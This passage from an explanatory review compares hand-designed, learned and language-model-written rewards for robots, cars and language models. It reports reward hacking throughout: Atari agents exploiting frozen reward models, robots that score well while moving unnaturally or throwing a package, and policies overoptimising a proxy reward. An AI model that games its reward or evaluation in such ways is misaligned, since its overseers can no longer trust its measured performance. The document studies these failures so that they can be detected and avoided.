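| Learned | Hidden | −120.8 | 0.040 |
| True | Hidden from the policy | 128.9 | 0.990 |

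The last row shows that a policy can feed someone without observing the food if its reward is right, so the policy's lack of that information doesn't explain the failure. A reward model without information about the food has to fit the rater's choices using other features, and this one relied more heavily on the spoon's position and some irrelevant joint movements. The robot trained with it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

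The success rate of 0.973 in the first row is surprising, because the learned reward in the main experiment achieved only 0.603. A larger reward network may be the reason. With the largest data set, feeding was the only task in which performance improved steadily as the network grew. In the reaching task, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. On small data sets, larger networks generally did worse. So a learned reward for feeding can work without any new labels, but test accuracy alone is little help in choosing the network.

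Itch scratching remained unsolved even under the best conditions Tien and colleagues could arrange, with more data, larger networks, error-free labels, no distractors and all the relevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target at some distance from its previous contact and without pressing too hard. The network had all of these quantities but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when it was given one more input, indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. That input is a piece of hand-designed reward, since someone has to write the rule that defines a scratch. For a task like this, writing one part of the reward by hand may be easier than collecting enough comparisons for the network to learn it.

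### Cues that researchers planted

The misleading features in these robot tasks arose by accident, but later studies have mostly planted them on purpose. This makes the failure easier to trace but doesn't show how common it is. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with such features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, still water is a sign of success. A reward model may therefore learn to reward still water, which an agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

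This happened in some training runs but not others. In a version with a row of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning had an average true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute differences like this to the number of runs in which the model learned the wrong feature. A designer who fits one reward model and gets a good policy may have been lucky.

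Their remedy is to choose the comparisons more carefully. The program picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward, then has the rater compare it with others until it has a place in an ordered list. Sorting 40 recordings this way takes at most 177 answers and determines the order of all 780 pairs. In the lava task, the average return rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. However, the improvements over the six tasks are only weakly significant, all the methods did badly on one of them, and a single wrong answer can misplace a recording relative to many others.

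Another remedy is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. A rater can resolve the ambiguity by adding "because it picks up the large box".

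To use such a sentence, the method turns both the recording and the reason into lists of numbers, $\phi$ and $\psi$, and splits the first into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training then pushes the model to account for the rater's choice through $\phi_{\parallel}$. The remainder still contributes to the reward, but in the stricter of two versions it has to be about the same for both recordings in a pair. Hwang and colleagues used simulated tasks where size and colour were correlated in training, then swapped the colours for testing. Their reward models were at best 1.5 times as accurate as those from the comparison methods. The method only helps when raters know and state their real reasons.

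Rewards inferred from demonstrations have the same weakness. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant it to keep liquids away from electronics. These follow-ups all use robot arms or grid worlds, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a simulated car.

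### Atari agents and frozen rewards

Researchers had seen cases of this problem some years earlier in Atari games. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons between clips at the beginning of training instead of throughout. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. An agent visits different situations as it improves, so a reward fitted only to early clips captures just part of the true reward. The early clips presumably contained many lost points and few won ones.

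In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly on nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that received new comparisons throughout, up to 6,800 in total. A program labelled the comparisons using the game score. For each game, the researchers then stopped updating the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

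| Game | Trained on game score | Updated reward model | New agent, frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 106,000 | 35,000 | Much worse than updated |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,640 | 3,000 | Much worse than updated |
| Private Eye | 42,500 | 52,000 | Much worse than updated |
| Beamrider | 5,170 | 4,100 | No clear gain |
| Breakout | 310 | 85 | No clear gain |
| Enduro | 1,930 | 1,200 | No clear gain |
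| Pong | 11 | 19 | No clear gain |
| Q*bert | 21,800 | 14,000 | No clear gain |
| Seaquest | 12,400 | 500 | No clear gain |

Training a new agent on a finished reward model didn't clearly help in any game, even though the agent no longer had to wait for the model to improve. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes. For the original agents, Ibarz and colleagues had found that predicted reward and game score generally agreed well over stretches of 1,000 steps when the labels came from the program. The agreement was rougher over 25 steps, and they think agents exploited this in games where the model rewards an event slightly too early or too late.

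The comparisons also didn't show how much better one clip was than the other. A program that always picks the clip with the higher score gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. Ibarz and colleagues name this as one reason for the agent's very low score in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the model undervalued rescuing divers compared with shooting enemies. The other reason is a flaw in a hand-designed part of the reward. They had added a small penalty for the end of a game, but the agent could make up for it by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

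### Training a second agent on the same reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* turns the frozen-model test into a general method. One agent, the sampler, trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips for comparison. When the sampler has finished training, the researchers freeze the reward model and use it to train a randomly initialised agent, the relearner. If the sampler behaves well and the relearner does not, the reward model on its own does not capture the task.

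In HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how much training the sampler received while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Samplers with more training earned higher true returns, but the relearners trained on their reward models earned lower ones. A sampler given 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running, while one given 1 million steps produces clips of every quality. The researchers suspect that the clips from the longer-trained sampler contain too little information about the transition from bad to good running, which is where a new agent starts.

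A second experiment, in a small world with two rooms, shows the cause more clearly. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, and since samplers mostly do so, few clips show the outer room. A neural network still assigns a reward to every position there, and by chance some of these values are higher than any in the inner room. Sometimes the relearner goes to one of these positions and earns almost no true reward. When the rewards from five separately fitted networks were averaged, all relearners did at least as well as their samplers, because the networks' accidental peaks fall in different places and partly cancel out.

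The sampler performed about the same with one network as with five, so someone who evaluated only the agent trained alongside the reward would have missed the difference. Both experiments use simple tasks, and the effect of training the sampler for longer did not clearly appear in the small grid worlds. Neither result is therefore strong evidence about which designs would help on a larger scale.

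### Do fresh labels repair the reward?

Many of these failures involve a reward model that stopped receiving labels. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. During normal training, some scores dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose. The exploit then appeared in new clips, where it was labelled as bad, and the reward model changed.

The feeding example suggests why this works. Suppose a rater compares a new recording in which the spoon ends up behind the head with one in which it stops at the mouth, and prefers the second. The signed reward would have predicted the opposite choice with near certainty. Because unexpected judgements change the model most, a few such comparisons could have a large effect, while thousands more frontal approaches would have none.

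Collecting the labels can take little time and money. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day's computing. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which 6,800 labels take about nine hours.

The timing of the labels is a bigger burden, because someone has to be available while the agent trains. In the Atari study, human raters labelled new clips about every six hours. A second agent may find a different loophole and need its own labels. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* argues that a reward which works only for the agent it was trained with can hardly be called a reward, and that the method is a way of training one policy. The agent also has to misbehave before anyone can label the misbehaviour, which does no harm in a simulator but might harm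 a real patient.

New labels also add the raters' own mistakes. In Pong and Breakout, human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to let the ball past and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The raters kept supplying labels throughout these runs, but more labels of the same kind could not correct the reward.

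Fresh labels did not fix the problem when Tien and colleagues tried them in their own setting. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten recordings from the latest policy, had the program compare them with each other and with all the old recordings, and then briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. Even with their smallest set of 40 old recordings, this adds 445 comparisons per round, or about 22,000 in total. The policy still behaved badly, even though the reward model's test error stayed low.

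This result conflicts with the Atari study, and it isn't clear why. The feeding reward has 40 input values, 21 of them irrelevant, so a model that stops rewarding one wrong feature may start rewarding another. Each round of retraining may also have been too short for the policy to unlearn its earlier behaviour. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it should not outweigh results from nine Atari games. But it means that collecting labels during training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and the resulting policy still needs to be tested against something other than the reward model's accuracy.

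Correcting an existing reward takes fewer labels than learning one from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a network to add a correction to a hand-designed proxy reward. Each comparison sets a recording of the current policy against one from a reference policy, so the labels focus on whatever the agent is currently exploiting. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning the whole reward, although the labels there also came from a program.

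## When is a hand-designed, a learned or a machine-written reward the better choice?

Designers can overlook faults in a reward they wrote themselves, as the audit of driving rewards found. A learned reward can predict people's choices well but still train a robot to spin its arm. Since 2023, many robotics researchers have tried a third approach, in which a language model writes the reward as program code and revises it using results from the trained agents. People can read this machine-written reward as they would a hand-designed one, but they don't have to work out the formula themselves.

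| | Hand-designed | Learned reward model | Machine-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | Every term and weight, and often the designers' reasons | Outputs for chosen inputs, and gradients near them | Every term and weight, but not the reasons for them |
| Aims it can express | Anything measurable that a person can put into a formula | Anything raters can recognise in a recording | Anything measurable that a language model can put into a formula |
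| Main cost | Expert time | Human labels, often throughout training | Dozens of training runs for one reward |
| Typical failure | A missing term, or a weight that is wrong over a whole episode | Rewarding a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour | Behaviour that only looks good on the measure used to select the code |
| How people find a fault | Compare the returns of a few episodes, and watch the agent | Train an agent and score it on something other than the model | Read the final code, and watch the agent |
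| How people repair it | Edit the formula | Collect new labels and refit | Edit the code, or describe the fault and search again |

### Twelve driving rewards in one simulator

Few studies compare all three kinds directly. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained cars in the CARLA simulator on twelve rewards. Four were hand-designed, two were written by language models, and six relied on vision-language models, which relate images to text. The researchers developed two of those six themselves, including the one they recommend.

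Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, describe a simple vision-based reward. A network converts the current image and the sentence "a collision is happening" into two lists of numbers, $u_t$ and $v$, and the reward is

$$r_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot v}{\lVert u_t \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The fraction is larger when the image matches the sentence, so the car gets a higher reward when its surroundings look less like a collision. Ye and colleagues describe the collision instead of safe driving because one sentence can't cover all the ways to drive safely. This method needs no human labels for the task, but the network is as hard to inspect as a reward fitted to comparisons.

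DriveVLM-RL, the reward that Huang and colleagues recommend, compares the scene with one sentence about a clear road and another about a crash. If a detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, a larger model examines several frames and describes the danger in words. The reward also uses measurements of the car's state and a fixed collision penalty, so it is partly hand-designed. The vision models score drives only during training, and the finished car drives without them.

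The table shows eight of the twelve rewards, tested on ten new routes in the town where the cars had trained. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Kind | Trips completed | Collisions per trip | Impact speed (km/h) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | Hand-designed, collisions only | 0% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Chen-SAC | Hand-designed, several terms | 50% | 0.50 | 16.04 | 24.32 |
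| ChatScene-PPO | Hand-designed, smooth driving | 40% | 0.60 | 6.05 | 14.78 |
| Revolve | Machine-written | 40% | 0.60 | 10.33 | 17.42 |
| Revolve-auto | Machine-written | 40% | 0.60 | 7.80 | 14.12 |
| LORD | Vision model | 0% | 0.07 | 1.52 | 0.36 |
| VLM-RL | Vision model | 40% | 0.10 | 10.09 | 14.38 |
| DriveVLM-RL | Vision model with fixed rules | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 | 14.54 |

TIRL-SAC and LORD have few collisions because their cars barely move. TIRL-SAC deducts 1 point for a collision and gives nothing otherwise, so a parked car earns the highest possible return. LORD has a similar flaw, since a car parked on an empty road looks no more like a collision than a car driving well does. TIRL-SAC's reward is a simple rule and LORD's uses a large neural network, but both fail because they reward only avoiding crashes.

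DriveVLM-RL completed the most trips, but only 17 of 30, compared with 15 for Chen-SAC. It also had six collisions in the 30 trips. The reported spread between its three runs is only consistent with zero, one and five collisions per run. A designer who trained only the car with five would have seen as many crashes as with Chen-SAC. The low average impact speed is also less impressive than it looks, because a run without collisions apparently counts as zero. The average and spread would fit two runs at zero and one at about 5.2 km/h, which is close to the figure for ChatScene-PPO.

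The comparison is also unfair to the machine-written rewards. Huang and colleagues took finished formulas from an earlier paper and didn't have a language model revise them for streets with pedestrians and cyclists. In four towns not used in training, ChatScene-PPO, which has a hand-designed reward, completed an average of 14.3% of trips and DriveVLM-RL only 5.8%, although DriveVLM-RL's average impact speed was less than half of ChatScene-PPO's. These results don't show that one kind of reward is generally better for driving.

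A further test suggests that fixed rules are worth keeping. Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The DriveVLM-RL cars averaged 476 such collisions during training, compared with 556 for ChatScene-PPO and 608 for VLM-RL. The vision model may have helped, but the DriveVLM-RL runs varied widely, and about 27% of episodes still included at least one of these collisions at the end of training. Huang and colleagues want to reduce the need for collision penalties because a car can't be allowed to learn by crashing on real roads. But a simulator can register every collision, so there is little reason to leave the penalty out when training in one.

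### Combining rules with learned rewards

Developers of language models face a similar choice. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models on maths, programming and logic with simple rules that check the final answer and the format of the response. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team avoided neural reward models on these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. DeepSeek has used learned rewards for other tasks. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever a program can check the answer and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last training stage of R1 also adds learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, while keeping the rules for reasoning. Rules can be hacked too, since a program can pass every test case without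 solving the general problem.

Rewards for robots and cars can combine rules and learned terms too, but the weights need care. Suppose a learned term gives between 0 and 1 point per step, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a rule deducts $P$ points if the car collides:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{1000} \hat r_t - P\,c$$

Here $c$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. With $P = 50$, a drive that ends in a collision has a higher return than a collision-free drive whenever its learned term is more than 50 points higher. Only a penalty above 1,000 guarantees that every collision-free drive has a higher return than every drive with a collision. Designers can also check the requirement separately and reject any policy that violates it, whatever its return.

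A rule can also supply information that a learned model fails to detect, such as whether the robot has just scratched successfully, and a learned correction can improve a hand-designed reward.

Another compromise is a learned reward that people can read. Bewley and Lecue, and also Kalra and Brown, use decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation and assign a reward at the end of each branch. In the feeding task, a tree fitted to frontal approaches might give 10 points unless the spoon is more than 5 cm in front of the mouth. The comparisons would be just as incomplete as before, but a reader could notice, before anyone trained a robot, that a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth would also earn 10 points.

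This advantage shrinks as the tree grows, since ten levels of tests can lead to 1,024 endings. People also have to understand the inputs, as with saliency maps.

### How a language model searches for a reward

A 2023 system called Eureka set the pattern for machine-written rewards. It works in rounds:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions.
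2. The system trains a separate policy on each reward function.
3. It keeps the reward function whose policy has the best task score.
4. The language model receives figures on how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes the next set.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of Eureka, in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best policy succeeded in 89% of trials and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model figures on its terms for reaching, pressing and centring. The model then revised those terms.

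The search tries to solve

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\right],$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces with reward $R$, and $F$ is the score used to judge that policy. Training maximises $R$, while the search maximises $F$. An error in $F$ can therefore lead to a reward function that produces the wrong behaviour, even if the code does exactly what the language model intended.

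In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package and pushes it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package there instead. This counted as a success because the task score only measured whether the package arrived.

Their own system, RDA, splits the instruction into smaller tasks and uses a vision-language model to assess each one from recordings. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso. The model assessed the hand contact as weak, and the revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the multiplier is 0, so the robot earns no reward for moving the package with one hand. Averaging the two values would give a multiplier of 0.4.

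Machine-written rewards did better than hand-designed ones in these experiments. On four humanoid tasks, the hand-designed rewards supplied with the simulator succeeded in 8% of trials, compared with 42% for RDA and slightly more for Eureka. GPT-4.1 rated RDA higher than Eureka for following the instructions, at 0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these ratings don't show whether people would agree.

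*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that also used human raters. They preferred its policies to those of rival methods in 51 to 63% of comparisons, a modest lead.

### A few comments from a person

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, measured how much human feedback adds to such a search. They compared their racing agents with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined over time. Their instruction was simply to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport.

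In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs to choose the best, and either one of the researchers or a language model commented on that agent's driving. The team ran the whole search ten times with each commenter.

| Result of ten searches | Human comments | Language-model comments |
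|---|---|---|
| Final agent stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | 10 | 3 |
| Final agent finished higher on average than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 |

The limits were the worst values among five GT Sophy agents, so staying within them is a reasonable standard for this game, though not for real roads.

Each search needs at most four human comments, whereas a learned reward can need thousands of comparisons. However, an expert who had helped to build the system wrote those comments. Each search also needs a lot of computing. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each search trains 20 agents for a fifth as long, which would take about 40 days on the same equipment.

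### Thirty ideas for improving the search

Researchers have proposed many refinements to the Eureka loop, but usually tested them with different language models, tasks and training methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD to compare them under matched conditions. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote all the rewards.

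In a comparison of six published methods on up to 21 robot tasks, REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks. It keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of only the best one. The other five methods were hard to rank.

They then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- ranking the rewards by whether the trained robot completed the task
- summarising the feedback before the language model received it
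- giving the language model the last four turns of its earlier work
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward

Chance alone could produce one or two apparent effects among 30 tests, so some of the effects on this short list may not be real. Including expert advice on reward design in the prompt had no clear benefit. Two new methods that combined a handful of simple choices ranked first and second overall. A designer can therefore start with a simple search and add refinements only if they help on the specific task.

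### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers then watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. The table compares their ratings with the benchmarks' own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
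|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple moving robots (MuJoCo) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistive robots (Assistax) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On the assistive tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, often because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the person. The benchmark's scores were probably based on better information there. With the humanoids, the raters could see that the robots were not walking or crawling normally, but the benchmark rewarded them for being in the right posture and moving forward.

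Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-designed reward supplied with the benchmark, but raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training caused this, the researchers hand-wrote two simple movement programs, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The reference reward was therefore flawed, and a search that uses it to select new rewards can produce rewards with the same flaw.

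An odd gait isn't necessarily dangerous, and the two raters often disagreed about what looked natural on the other tasks. Across all the tasks where they rated naturalness, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had very low naturalness ratings. But one policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A brief peak in a simulator may overstate the force a real robot would apply, but the reward for a task that involves touching a patient should penalize it.

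The same simulator has a separate reward meant to represent human preferences, and this policy scored poorly on it. A simple limit on force would also have flagged the policy. A designer using machine-written rewards can reserve a few such measurements for the final check, so that the search cannot exploit them.

### Is the code still inspectable if an opaque model selected it?

A person can read machine-written reward code and check it like any other formula, for instance by comparing its returns for a good and a bad episode. This check works the same way whether a human, a benchmark or a neural network selected the code. In the package task, a reader can see from the code that the robot earns nothing for pushing with one hand.

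The reasons behind the code are harder to recover. The same reward favours pushing the package at about 0.4 metres per second. You could ask a human designer why they chose that speed. But when a vision-language model selects the code, the number remains because a policy trained with it received good ratings, and nobody can read the model's network to find out why it gave them.

Those ratings can be badly wrong. In BIRD, the model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters, so the model was least reliable in choosing between good policies. On a trotting task in the study by Sadikoglu and colleagues, a video model gave 3.94 out of 5 to a policy whose measured performance was zero. That measure multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score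 zero. The robot may have moved its legs correctly but at the wrong speed, although the user had asked it to walk forward.

In the racing study, the vision-language model received video and measurements of the drive, such as the car's recorded states and actions. It agreed with people 74% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

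Searching through many rewards makes such errors more serious. Suppose 2% of candidate rewards produce a harmful policy that the model rates as excellent. In a search that trains 40 policies, the chance of getting at least one such policy is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Since the search keeps the policy with the highest rating, it may well select that one. The 2% is invented, and real candidates are not independent, but the example shows why a search can often select a harmful policy even when few candidate rewards produce one.

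Simple automatic checks on the code have not solved this problem. A program used in developing BIRD's new methods tested whether each candidate reward gave an expert policy a higher score than a random one, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out bad racing rewards by comparing them with earlier judgements of recorded drives. The filter needed about 100 judgements to clearly beat guessing, but each search collected at most 40.

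Similarity to a trusted formula is also a poor guide to how well a reward will work. In BIRD, the distance between a machine-written reward and the reference reward had almost no correlation with the trained robot's score, and the racing study found a similarly weak relationship.

People can read machine-written reward code, but the model that selected it also shapes the reward, so they need to check that model too, much as they would check a learned reward. They can keep its ratings, watch a sample of the policies it accepted and rejected, and confirm that it could observe what mattered. BIRD rendered some clips again after people watched them and found that the camera view hid the relevant part of the task.

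### Conditions that favour each kind

A hand-designed reward makes most sense when the designers can measure everything important and need only a few terms. It also suits firm limits, such as a maximum contact force or a minimum blood glucose level, because an outsider can check the limit without trusting a neural network. Someone still has to calculate the returns of whole episodes.

A learned reward is worth the effort when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot define it with the available measurements. Comfort during assistance is a likely example. The designers also need varied recordings and raters who can label new exploits during training.

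Machine-written reward code suits tasks where the aim is measurable but the formula is hard to tune, and where the simulator is fast enough for dozens of training runs. In the robot experiments, it outperformed hand-designed rewards by enough to be worth trying on such tasks. Someone should watch how the best policies behave before accepting the code. Machine-written rewards would be a poor choice for training directly on a patient or a public road, because the search tries many candidate rewards and discards most of them.

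Many tasks have parts that call for different kinds of reward. For the scratching robot, a designer could let a language model write the reward code for reaching the itch and use patients' comparisons to judge how the scratch feels, but should set the limit on force by hand.

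## Why does more training data not remove the need to test the reward?

More training data can mean more comparisons for fitting the reward model or more experience for training the policy. More comparisons reduce the reward model's random errors, but more experience leaves the reward model unchanged and gives the policy longer to find the errors that remain. The same reward can therefore produce a good policy at first and a bad one after ten times as much training. Hand-designed rewards have the same problem, as Pan and colleagues found when they trained a Riverraid agent for longer.

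### Situations that the comparisons miss

Suppose that one comparison in 100,000 shows a decisive situation, such as a spoon moving behind a patient's head. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a set of $N$ includes at least one such case is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-N/100{,}000}.$$

| Comparisons | Chance of including the situation |
|---|---|
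| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A test set of 1,770 comparisons would have less than a 2% chance of including the situation, so a check of the model's accuracy would probably miss it too. Even a training set that includes it once gives the model only one label to learn from, and the rater may get that label wrong.

These figures are also optimistic, because real comparisons often reuse the same recordings. Tien and colleagues' robots failed to learn from 52,326 comparisons, which came from only 324 recordings. If the situation appears in one recording in 200,000, or about one pair in 100,000, the chance that any of the 324 recordings shows it is about 0.16%. If each comparison used two new recordings, the same number of comparisons would have a 41% chance of including it.

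A situation that is rare in the training data can become common when an agent is trained on the reward model. An agent that reaches it by chance in one of every 100,000 episodes will encounter it about ten times in a million episodes. If the reward model scores it highly, those few encounters may be enough for the agent to learn to seek it, and the final policy may reach it in every episode.

### Labelling mistakes that do not average out

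Random labelling mistakes do less harm than you might expect. If a rater would pick the better clip with probability $P$ and someone then flips a random share $\epsilon$ of the labels, the better clip wins with probability

$$P' = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon(1-P).$$

Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the probability that the better clip is preferred from 0.9 to 0.66, or from 0.6 to 0.54. The better clip still wins more than half the time, so enough comparisons will recover the right order.

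Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four public datasets of comparisons between language-model answers. With 30% of the labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. They call the datasets extremely robust to noise, which slightly overstates the result because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. A model with a best accuracy of 70% that keeps 79% of it scores 55%, barely better than chance.

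More labels don't correct a consistent bias. Suppose raters compare videos of a robot scratching a patient's itch, and the videos don't show how hard the robot presses. Patients would prefer the gentler of two runs, but 60% of raters pick the rougher one because it is faster. The estimate of that 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after 100 comparisons and about 1 point after 10,000, so the extra labels only make the reward model more likely to rank the rougher run higher.

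If such pairs make up 1% of the data, only 0.6% of all labels are wrong, far fewer than the 30% that Shen and colleagues flipped. But these errors all favor the same wrong choice in the same situation, so they reverse the ranking there.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers report that they told raters lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. More labels from people who don't click the links would only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score such answers highly.

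### How the true reward rises and then falls

Outside a simulator, tracking the true reward throughout training would mean asking people at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they call the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then fitted smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels and optimised a language model's answers against each proxy.

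They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over everything the policy might do. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours things that the old one rarely did. Suppose a driving policy stops on the highway ramp in 1% of episodes and merges in the other 99%. A new policy that stops half the time has a divergence of 1.6 from it, and one that always stops has a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6. If the old policy never stopped, the divergence would be infinite.

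Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, doesn't train the policy at all: the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The divergence is then $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

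The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ is how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero. This is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A plot in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but according to the formula it is the position of the peak.) Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and the height of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta d$.

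With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A designer who tested this reward model with 10 answers would see a large improvement and no sign of the decline. The proxy reward doesn't show the decline either, because it keeps rising throughout.

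Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula in their setting. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at zero, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

The curves are averages, and results for individual questions are much more erratic. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model, which is itself only a neural network, therefore scored a pothole above the usual answer, a sponge.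 The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and people's judgments.

### Noise alone does not explain the fall

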